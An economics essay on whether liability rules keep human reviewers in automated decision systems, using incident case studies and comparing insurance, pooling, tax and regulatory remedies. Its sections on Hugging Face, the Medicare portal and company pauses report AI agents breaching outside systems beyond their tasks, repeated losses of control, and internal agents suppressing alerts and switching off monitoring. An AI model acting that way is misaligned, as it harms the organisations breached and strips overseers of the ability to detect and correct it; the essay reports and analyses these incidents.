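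AI exclusions offer a better test of whether liability keeps reviewers employed. Insurers normally add new exclusions when a policy is renewed, and renewal dates have little to do with how a company uses AI. Researchers could compare companies whose insurers added an exclusion in January with otherwise similar companies that renewed in December, much as Boomhower used licence renewals in Texas. If liability does keep reviewers employed, companies with enough money to pay for their own errors should add reviewers after losing cover, while companies with little money should not. Researchers lack data on how many reviewers each company has and how often they stop a decision. Insurers could collect it on their application forms, where some already ask about AI.

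## Incidents in automated systems and who paid for them

Accidents provide the most detailed evidence about missing checks. Investigators often establish which check was missing, and court cases and company accounts show who paid.

Accidents are a skewed sample, though. When a reviewer stops a faulty payment, there is usually no public record of it. Suppose 900 companies use human review and each has a 1% yearly chance of an accident, while 100 companies do without it and each has a 2% chance. In an average year, nine companies with review and two without it have an accident. Someone who studied only those eleven accidents might conclude that review does little, although it prevented nine others. The table is also biased because every case in it involves a missing check, and it doesn't include the organisations that skip the same check and never have an accident. It is better evidence of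 who pays for accidents than of how well checks prevent them.

| Case | Missing check | Total loss | Who bore it | What the operator paid | Checks added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A second technician to check a software installation | Over $460 million | Knight's shareholders | Almost the whole loss, and a $12 million fine | Outside review of its controls, on the regulator's orders |
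| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A trial of the update on a few computers | About $5.4 billion | Its customers, and their customers | Nothing to Delta by June 2026; says it owes Delta under $10 million | Gradual release of updates |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | An official's check of each debt | At least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, of which A$751 million collected | About 433,000 people on welfare, later taxpayers | Refunds, and A$587 million in agreed compensation | No more debts based only on averaged income |
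| Hugging Face, 2026 | Monitoring that alerted staff in time | No public estimate | Hugging Face | No court-ordered payment by mid-November 2026 | Stricter isolation of tests, more monitoring |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Monitoring that alerted staff in time | No public estimate | The Australian government | No penalty | Immediate reporting of incidents |

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American firm that traded shares on behalf of other brokers' customers. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software. According to an order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in October 2013, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of Knight's eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran code that Knight no longer used and sent out unintended orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while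 trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. A check costing $200 in staff time would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of this loss by more than one in 2.3 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

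The reasons economic theory gives for neglect don't fit this case well. The loss fell on Knight itself, not on outside victims. Within days it needed $400 million from a group of investors, who took most of the company in return, and in 2013 it merged with a rival, Getco. Its shares lost about three quarters of their value in two days. Society lost less than Knight did, because much of the money went to traders on the other side of its mistaken orders. Knight therefore had more reason than society to want the installation checked.

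A firm may therefore fail to guard against an error even when it bears the cost. Most likely, nobody at Knight had asked what a half-finished installation could do, so nobody weighed the cost of a check against the possible loss. Earlier installations had not ruined the company, so experience would not have prompted the question.

A supporter of the stakes-based argument could fairly reply that no firm prevents every accident, and that Knight suffered severe financial losses. Its rivals could learn from those losses, and the SEC made Knight hire an outside consultant to review its controls. But rivals can learn this way only if accidents are frequent enough for them to see one and the firm responsible visibly suffers. They would get a much weaker warning from a company whose error mostly harmed people outside it.

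### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. In its own analysis, CrowdStrike found that the update required 21 pieces of data but the software supplied only 20. An automated program that checks each update before release should have caught the error, but it had a bug and passed the file. CrowdStrike trusted the program and its record of earlier successful updates, so it sent the file to customers worldwide at the same time.

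A person reading the file might well have missed the error, but installing the update on a few computers would have revealed it within minutes, so the problem was more a missing test than missing human review. Delta Air Lines alleges that CrowdStrike bypassed required verification and skipped basic quality assurance, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. CrowdStrike's shareholders made a similar claim, citing former employees who said the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the shareholders' case in January 2026. He ruled on whether the company had deceived investors, not whether it had tested its software properly.

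ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to affected companies. The estimate, from the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies and excludes Microsoft, so the full loss was higher. Parametrix expected insurance to pay for only 10% to 20% of the estimated loss.

Delta's case shows most clearly how little of the outage's cost CrowdStrike might legally have to pay. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its loss at more than $500 million. According to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer maintained that the company's liability should be less than $10 million. If he is right, CrowdStrike's share of Delta's loss is at most 2%. At 2%, it would owe about $108 million of the $5.4 billion.

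Delta is trying to get past this limit by proving gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that courts often refuse to enforce a contractual cap. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia state judge let Delta proceed with that claim in May 2025. The judge dismissed a fraud allegation, and Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that both cases were still pending in June 2026, almost two years after the outage.

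Passengers have even less chance of recovering money from CrowdStrike. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that a federal judge rejected their class action because the US Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in a one-word ruling. Passengers can still pursue Delta, and *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a judge has revived some of their claims. Delta has also paid for some passengers' refunds, hotels and meals, although CrowdStrike, which made the mistake, had paid Delta nothing.

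United Airlines' cyber insurer is also resisting payment. It told a court that it owes nothing for the airline's CrowdStrike losses because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If that is true, those third parties paid for United's loss, but the insurer is making the claim to avoid paying.

Shareholders punished CrowdStrike far more than the courts have. Its shares fell 32% in 11 days, cutting its market value by $25 billion, more than four times the estimated loss to large customers. But by early 2025 the shares had risen above their pre-outage level, so shareholders who kept them lost little. The outage harmed CrowdStrike's own customers, the group whose anger a company has most reason to fear. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install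 them. It did so before any court had ruled on its liability, which favours the stakes-based argument.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme replaced human checking with software. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, compares the earnings recipients report with their tax records. Before the scheme, when the figures differed, an official investigated and could ask the employer what the person had earned in each fortnight. From 2015 the agency left most of this work to recipients. If they could not prove their earnings, sometimes from years before, the software divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

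Averaging a year's income gives inaccurate results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and correctly claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half. The software would spread her income evenly, at A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, flag her as having worked while claiming, and demand money back. An official with her payslips would see that she owed nothing.

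In a 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average debt was about A$4,100, a large sum for someone on benefits but too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

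Insolvency was not a factor, because a national government can always pay a bill of this size in its own currency. At first its errors brought in money, because every wrong debt that somebody paid counted towards the savings ministers had promised. Reviewers who caught the errors would have reduced those savings. In the terms of the rule for keeping review, review had a negative private value for the government as long as its victims did not sue, even though its social value was high.

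The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 shows how long the government avoided testing the scheme's legality in court. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the method of averaging income was unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member began ruling against debts based on averaging, and the government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and they were not binding in other cases, so other recipients could not rely on them. The scheme continued until a recipient with free legal help sued in the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in November 2019 and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

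The government eventually refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, after the Royal Commission's evidence led victims to reopen the case. The two payments total A$587 million, or a little under A$1,400 for each person the government wrongly pursued, before legal costs. Evidence to the Commission suggested that, even before the 2025 agreement, Robodebt had cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved.

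A government that had expected this outcome in 2015 would have kept its officials' check, so the case can be read as a costly mistake about the odds, like Knight's. Taxpayers, rather than the people who removed the check, paid for it up to ten years later, when most of the ministers responsible had left office. A company's managers can also leave before the bill arrives, but its share price may reflect the risk while they are still there, whereas voters have no equivalent measure.

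### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to remove human review from many decisions that could harm others. It assesses whether product changes could endanger users' privacy, harm children or spread false or violent content. Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (NPR, May 2025) describes internal documents about automating up to 90% of these assessments. Human reviewers used to have to approve changes. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate AI decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

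Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for novel and complex ones. But according to the documents, it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would make harm to the outside world harder to prevent. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the group that reviews product risks, and a senior compliance executive told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual ones.

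Meta's plan might be right for society as well as for Meta. If the 10% of reviews that people still do include nearly all of the dangerous changes, removing people from the other 90% would save money and barely raise the risk. This depends on how well the changes are sorted. The sorting relies on answers from the product team, which has a reason to describe its change as routine if it wants to launch. Judging the plan would require knowing how many harmful changes human reviewers used to stop and how many the software stops now.

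The law seems to affect where people remain involved. Since 2019, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that came with a $5 billion penalty has required Meta to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product. The order gives Meta a strong reason to have a review process, but a weaker reason to staff it with people. The internal documents also said that decisions about users in the European Union, which has stricter rules for large platforms, would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. This fits with Meta taking more care where it could pay more, but it could also reflect how the company divides its work.

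### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI had also missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

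Hugging Face bore the immediate costs. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, has said that they stole no critical data. But the investigation took longer than it might have, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a report from a conference in Helsinki. Safety restrictions stopped commercial AI models from analysing the attack, so the company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt.

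Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for $100 million of computing power to develop better defences, as the headline of TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) suggests. He told CNN that his company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI had accepted, he said only that talks were going well.

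In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). If a company worth that much prefers not to sue, a small business whose records an agent has damaged is unlikely to sue either. But Delangue's business depends on cooperation with AI developers, which gave him a reason not to sue that most victims lack, so other victims may be less reluctant than he was.

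A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The suit asks the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) reports that fifteen states demanded answers from the company in August. Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later.

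California filed the most ambitious case on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. The state argues that governments, businesses and internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A victim's own lawsuit would miss this externalized cost, because it includes what people spend defending against attacks that never reach them.

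The penalties California seeks may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted, for example, one violation for each customer who read a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a judge could order it to change how it tests models, which could cost it more than the penalties. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

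An OpenAI spokesman said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The claim has some support, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. But who should pay for a problem doesn't depend on how common it is.

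### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting public health statistics when it gained access to private files on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The files held general Medicare data, and OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government in September through a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

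The direct harm was small, and the prime minister called the incident minor. The government bore the cost of responding, which included a taskforce and a rapid review (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. The agent broke no existing law, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI therefore bore almost none of the cost, apart from the damage to its reputation.

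OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to that damage at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He apologised and described new internal measures against rogue agents, including reporting incidents immediately (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). A consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* objected that the commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them".

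### The companies' own pauses

AI companies also stopped some of their own work after these incidents. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it paused further training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. It then shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

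The pauses are the best evidence for the optimists in these cases. No court had ordered OpenAI to pay anything, and its victims were strangers. Studies of banks and polluters suggest that harm to strangers hardly hurts a company's reputation. Yet OpenAI paused and lost time against its rivals. One likely reason is that its customers run the same kind of agents on their own systems, so they could see an attack on a stranger as a warning about the product they were buying. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know that it could control its models.

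It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of the law. The fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, two weeks before the company announced its first pause, and several governments were considering new rules. A company that expects regulation may act early to make it milder. This is consistent with the stakes-based argument, because the threat of regulation also gives a company something to lose, but the restraint would then depend on governments keeping up that threat.

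The pauses also show that OpenAI was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but not that its checks became effective. The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced its first pause. California also says OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and stronger monitoring does little if the systems it covers can disable it.

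Damage to its reputation seems to have been much of the reason OpenAI paused, but companies still control much of what the public learns about incidents. OpenAI has made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to California's investigators, according to SGGP. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies in Australia may decide for themselves whether to disclose most such incidents. OpenAI did tell the Australian government about a breach that the government had not noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a law that made such reports compulsory. Without one, a company can avoid damage to its reputation by keeping an incident secret.

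## Laws and proposals that would make deployers bear more of the loss

Concern for its reputation does not reliably lead a company to keep its reviewers, but lawmakers can give it other reasons. In the rule d × min(sL, A) ≥ C, they can raise A, the amount the company can lose, or s, the share of the loss it pays. If a loss would be too large for any company to pay, lawmakers can charge for the risk in advance. They can also require the company to keep reviewers regardless of this calculation.

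Three companies from earlier examples help to compare these remedies. Review would cost each of them $2 million a year, and each drops it.

| Company | Possible loss | Yearly value of review to the company | What it would take to keep review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has $300 million and would pay in full if it could | $10 billion | $1.5 million | At least $400 million to lose |
| Has $20 billion but pays 3% of the loss | $10 billion | $1.5 million | A share of at least 4% |
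| Has $100 billion and would pay in full if it could | $1 trillion | $1 million | At least $200 billion to lose |

### Giving companies more to lose

The company with $300 million would keep its reviewers if the law made it hold a little over $100 million more. Requiring it to buy insurance for the same amount would also work if the insurer charged a lower premium for verified review. The AI policies now on sale pay up to about $50 million each, so the company would have to combine several. Texas's experience with requiring bonds from oil drillers suggests that requirements like these reduce harm but drive out many small companies.

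The United States went further for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage to the public than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. The two layers provide about $16.3 billion per accident, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to provide more, but the Act does not specify a source of funds.

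Reactor owners accept all liability for damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors on these terms until the end of 2065.

The private layer is fairly cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the accident that led to the most claims. No accident has yet caused enough damage to use the second layer.

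The Act does more to compensate victims than to make any one owner careful. After the largest accident that the two layers could cover, the responsible owner would pay about $166 million per reactor, which is about 1% of the total and the same amount every other owner would pay. The responsible owner would also lose its reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but most AI deployers have nothing comparable to lose.

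A pool could make a small deployer less careful. Suppose that 95 deployers, each with $300 million, had to share losses equally, and that one of them caused the $10 billion accident. Each would owe about $105 million, so the company responsible would lose that much instead of its entire $300 million. Review would then be worth about $530,000 a year to it instead of $1.5 million. Its review would also save the other 94 companies almost $50 million a year between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it. They would need the power to expel a member that refused, or a regulator that could close it down. The nuclear pool has such a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor.

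### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

Trout argued for a similar scheme in his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy insurance and pay for catastrophic losses, up to a limit, even if they had been careful. Nobody else would be liable. He chose developers mainly because he thinks they can prevent these losses most cheaply.

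Making only the developer liable would probably help victims, but it would remove a deployer's legal reason to keep human review, because the deployer would bear none of a catastrophic loss. The developer could require review in its contract with the deployer, since a developer liable for the whole $10 billion would save $50 million a year if the deployer spent $2 million on reviewers. But the developer would have to find out whether each customer's reviewers actually read what they approve.

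The main objection to copying Price-Anderson is that its cap on liability is a subsidy. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say the cap protects the nuclear industry from the full cost of a major accident and distorts energy markets. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and, according to media reports, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Small reactors get more help. The owner of a plant with reactors below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

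In the $10 billion example, a cap on liability can subsidise the risk even if the company keeps human review. Suppose the company has $20 billion, so without a cap it would have to pay for the whole loss. A $1 billion cap reduces the value of review to the company from $50 million a year to $5 million, but review costs only $2 million, so the company keeps its reviewers. If the system earns $10 million a year, the company expects a profit of $3 million after paying $2 million for review and an expected $5 million for accidents. Without the cap, it would expect to lose $42 million a year and would not use the system, which would be better for society.

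Supporters of Price-Anderson reply that it gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. That matters where victims now recover little. The company that pays 3% of the loss expects to pay $300 million. If it had to give up its legal defences in return for a $1 billion cap, it might pay more than three times as much, and it would keep its reviewers. A cap below $400 million would not be enough to make it keep them. So whether a cap raises or lowers what a company pays depends on how much victims could have collected without it.

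### Making companies pay a larger share

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation, mainly from developers, for harm caused by software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The 1985 directive it replaces let countries cap a producer's liability for identical products at about €70 million, but the new one does not.

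The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses or discrimination alone, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software could not use it. Most deployers also fall outside the directive. A hospital counts as the manufacturer of a diagnostic system only if it builds the system or substantially changes one it bought. The directive gives developers a stronger reason to make their models safe, but does little to make an ordinary deployer keep its human reviewers.

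A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have applied directly to deployers. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. In the earlier example in which the deployer paid 3.75% of the loss, half of the people who claimed could prove causation. If the presumption had raised that to 60%, the deployer would have paid 4.5%, enough for it to restore human review. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people harmed by a careless deployer must rely on each country's own rules of proof.

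In the United States, state judges have made most liability law, and courts have not settled how it applies to AI. A 2025 California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. That should make both deployers and developers bear more of the loss.

Two federal bills from 2025 would divide the loss differently. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defects under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools that professionals use, if the developers published information about how their models work. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for the advice they gave. The Lummis bill might strengthen human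 review, because a lawyer who cannot pass the loss on to a developer has more reason to check the software's work. But a small law firm could not pay for a large loss, so its clients might bear more of it.

A tax could cover losses for which nobody sues. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concluded that the law should use liability in full and add a tax only to make up for harm that escapes lawsuits. Liability has the advantage that the injurer pays for harm that has occurred, so the state does not need to estimate expected harm.

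To persuade the company that pays 3% of the loss to keep human review, the tax would have to be at least $500,000 a year lower with review than without it. A flat tax on each AI system would not change the company's decision about reviewers, though it might persuade the company not to use the system. As with insurance, the discount works only if the tax authority can distinguish good review from mere sign-off.

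### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

The company with $100 billion would still drop review even if its victims could collect everything it owned. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests making such a company pay more for smaller accidents. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, in "near miss" cases, where a company has caused harm that it can pay for but that is associated with a much larger risk.

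Suppose there are 100 smaller accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, and human review lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000 and that of a smaller accident by one in 1,000. The company could pay only $100 billion after a catastrophe, leaving $900 billion unpaid. To make up for this, a court would have to charge it $9 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident. Review would then save the company an expected $9 million a year in punitive damages and $1 million in catastrophe losses, which together equal the full value of review to society.

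The court would have to estimate how often such accidents turn into catastrophes, even though none had yet become one. The table shows the effect of an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. It leaves out compensation for the smaller accidents, which would add little.

| Court's estimate of smaller accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each smaller accident | Yearly value of review to the company | Does it keep review? |
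|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90 billion | $91 million | Yes |
| 100 (correct) | $9 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| 1,000 | $900 million | $1.9 million | No |

In the first row, the company loses nine tenths of its money over an accident that may have done little damage. In the third, it goes back to using no reviewers. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the estimate would be. The direct harm seems to have been modest, but a court would have to decide how likely agents that behaved this way were to cause a disaster, and experts could easily disagree about that by more than a factor of ten.

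Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to Weil's idea. Nobody has used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It may be hard to find smaller harms that are correlated with the large risk. Courts would have to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely. The signal to companies would be so unclear that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. Punitive damages would also give companies another reason to conceal small accidents.

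Weil accepts some of these limits. His method does not work for risks that give no warning before they cause a disaster, and it does little about harms with a long or unclear chain of causes, such as those that result when a company speeds up its rivals by revealing how it trained a model. AI developers might also move to countries with weaker liability. He still thinks liability should be the centre of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps.

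Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If the company responsible for a catastrophe could not pay all the damages, the other frontier AI companies would cover the rest. The scheme follows the American funds through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which the law could approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

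Friedman recognises that companies may take more risk if their rivals will help to pay. His simplest answer is to have rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He also considers exceptions, since the collapse of a company close to a safety breakthrough might leave its staff and technology with a less careful competitor.

With that safeguard, the scheme would not by itself change the responsible company's decision about review. Suppose there are five frontier companies with $100 billion each. The one that drops its reviewers still has $100 billion to lose, so review is still worth $1 million a year to it, less than the $2 million cost. But the other four could each lose $100 billion as well, so each would also gain $1 million a year from that company's review. Together the five would gain $5 million a year, more than the review costs.

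Friedman expects the frontier companies to make safety agreements with each other, agree on outside audits and set up joint insurance that charges safer members less. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law to make this easier. In the example, no single rival gains enough to pay for the review alone, so at least some of them must cooperate. They are also competing to be first and may not want to let each other's inspectors in. If they did cooperate, the scheme would restore review at their own companies but would not cover a hospital or a bank.

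Friedman points out that his scheme also depends on courts finding the first company liable. If they rarely do, its rivals face little risk of having to pay. Shared residual liability therefore complements rules that make it easier for victims to win.

### A government insurer that charges for risk

Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters and charge them according to their risk. Governments already do something similar through terrorism reinsurance and the nuclear indemnity programme. Trout argues that a government already bears much of this risk, because it can't credibly promise to leave victims of a major disaster without help. A compulsory fee would at least collect money for that risk in advance. Because developers would pay before anything went wrong, the fee would also charge them for the risk of disasters too large for even a government to cover.

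Past nuclear indemnity fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so being careful did not lower an owner's fee. Under Trout's plan, a developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, based on how likely experts thought various disasters were at that scale.

Some of these experts would work for the developers, who have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what the others will say. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted, for example if 30% of experts put a risk above 1% when the group had predicted that only 15% would. The method depends on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, which makes an honest answer their best chance of a bonus. Trout also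 suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fining companies that agree on their answers beforehand.

A fee that fully reflected risk would lead the company in the $1 trillion example to keep its reviewers, because doing so would lower its fee by $10 million a year. But a fee charged per training run cannot reflect reviewers a deployer hires later. Unless the government also charged deployers, the fee would have the same weakness as the nuclear fees. It is also doubtful that experts could detect a difference in risk of one in 100,000. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. For now, a government could probably rank companies by how careful they were, but not price review accurately.

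Testing systems before release may need less precise estimates. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model AI systems whose effects on other people are uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone. If testing costs little, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome for society, even when developers have limited liability. This makes sense because a good test can stop a dangerous system before it causes a loss its developer could not pay for, while liability discourages the smaller harms that remain.

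The same combination could apply to human review. A regulator could require a trial before a deployer dismisses its reviewers, in which the reviewers and the software examine the same cases, including planted errors. The trial would measure d for ordinary mistakes, but it is unlikely to capture an error that occurs once in 10,000 years.

### Requiring review directly

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that liability does much about the rarest disasters. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that such losses are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them instead of paying to prevent them. If so, raising A or s would not change what managers do, and a direct requirement has a clear advantage over liability.

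Shavell worked out in the 1980s when safety regulation is better than liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares them on four points:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
- how much each system costs to run

Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators must check companies that never have an accident.

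*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that companies know how much harm they could do, while the regulator knows only the range and average across all companies. Under liability, dangerous companies generally take more care than safe ones, but all of them take too little unless they are sure to be sued and can pay. Regulation holds every company to the same standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

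Shavell illustrates this with parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each extra dollar spent on care reduces the remaining chance of an accident by about a tenth. The best amount to spend is about $69 for the safest party and $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator who cannot tell them apart would require $86.12 from everyone. The table compares this uniform standard with liability and gives the best standard if the law uses both.

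| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Whom that standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the first two rows, the best policy combines a fairly low standard for everyone with liability, which pushes the more dangerous parties to do more. In the last row, liability is too weak to add anything to the standard. Regulation also works better when the parties pose similar risks, because one standard then suits most of them.

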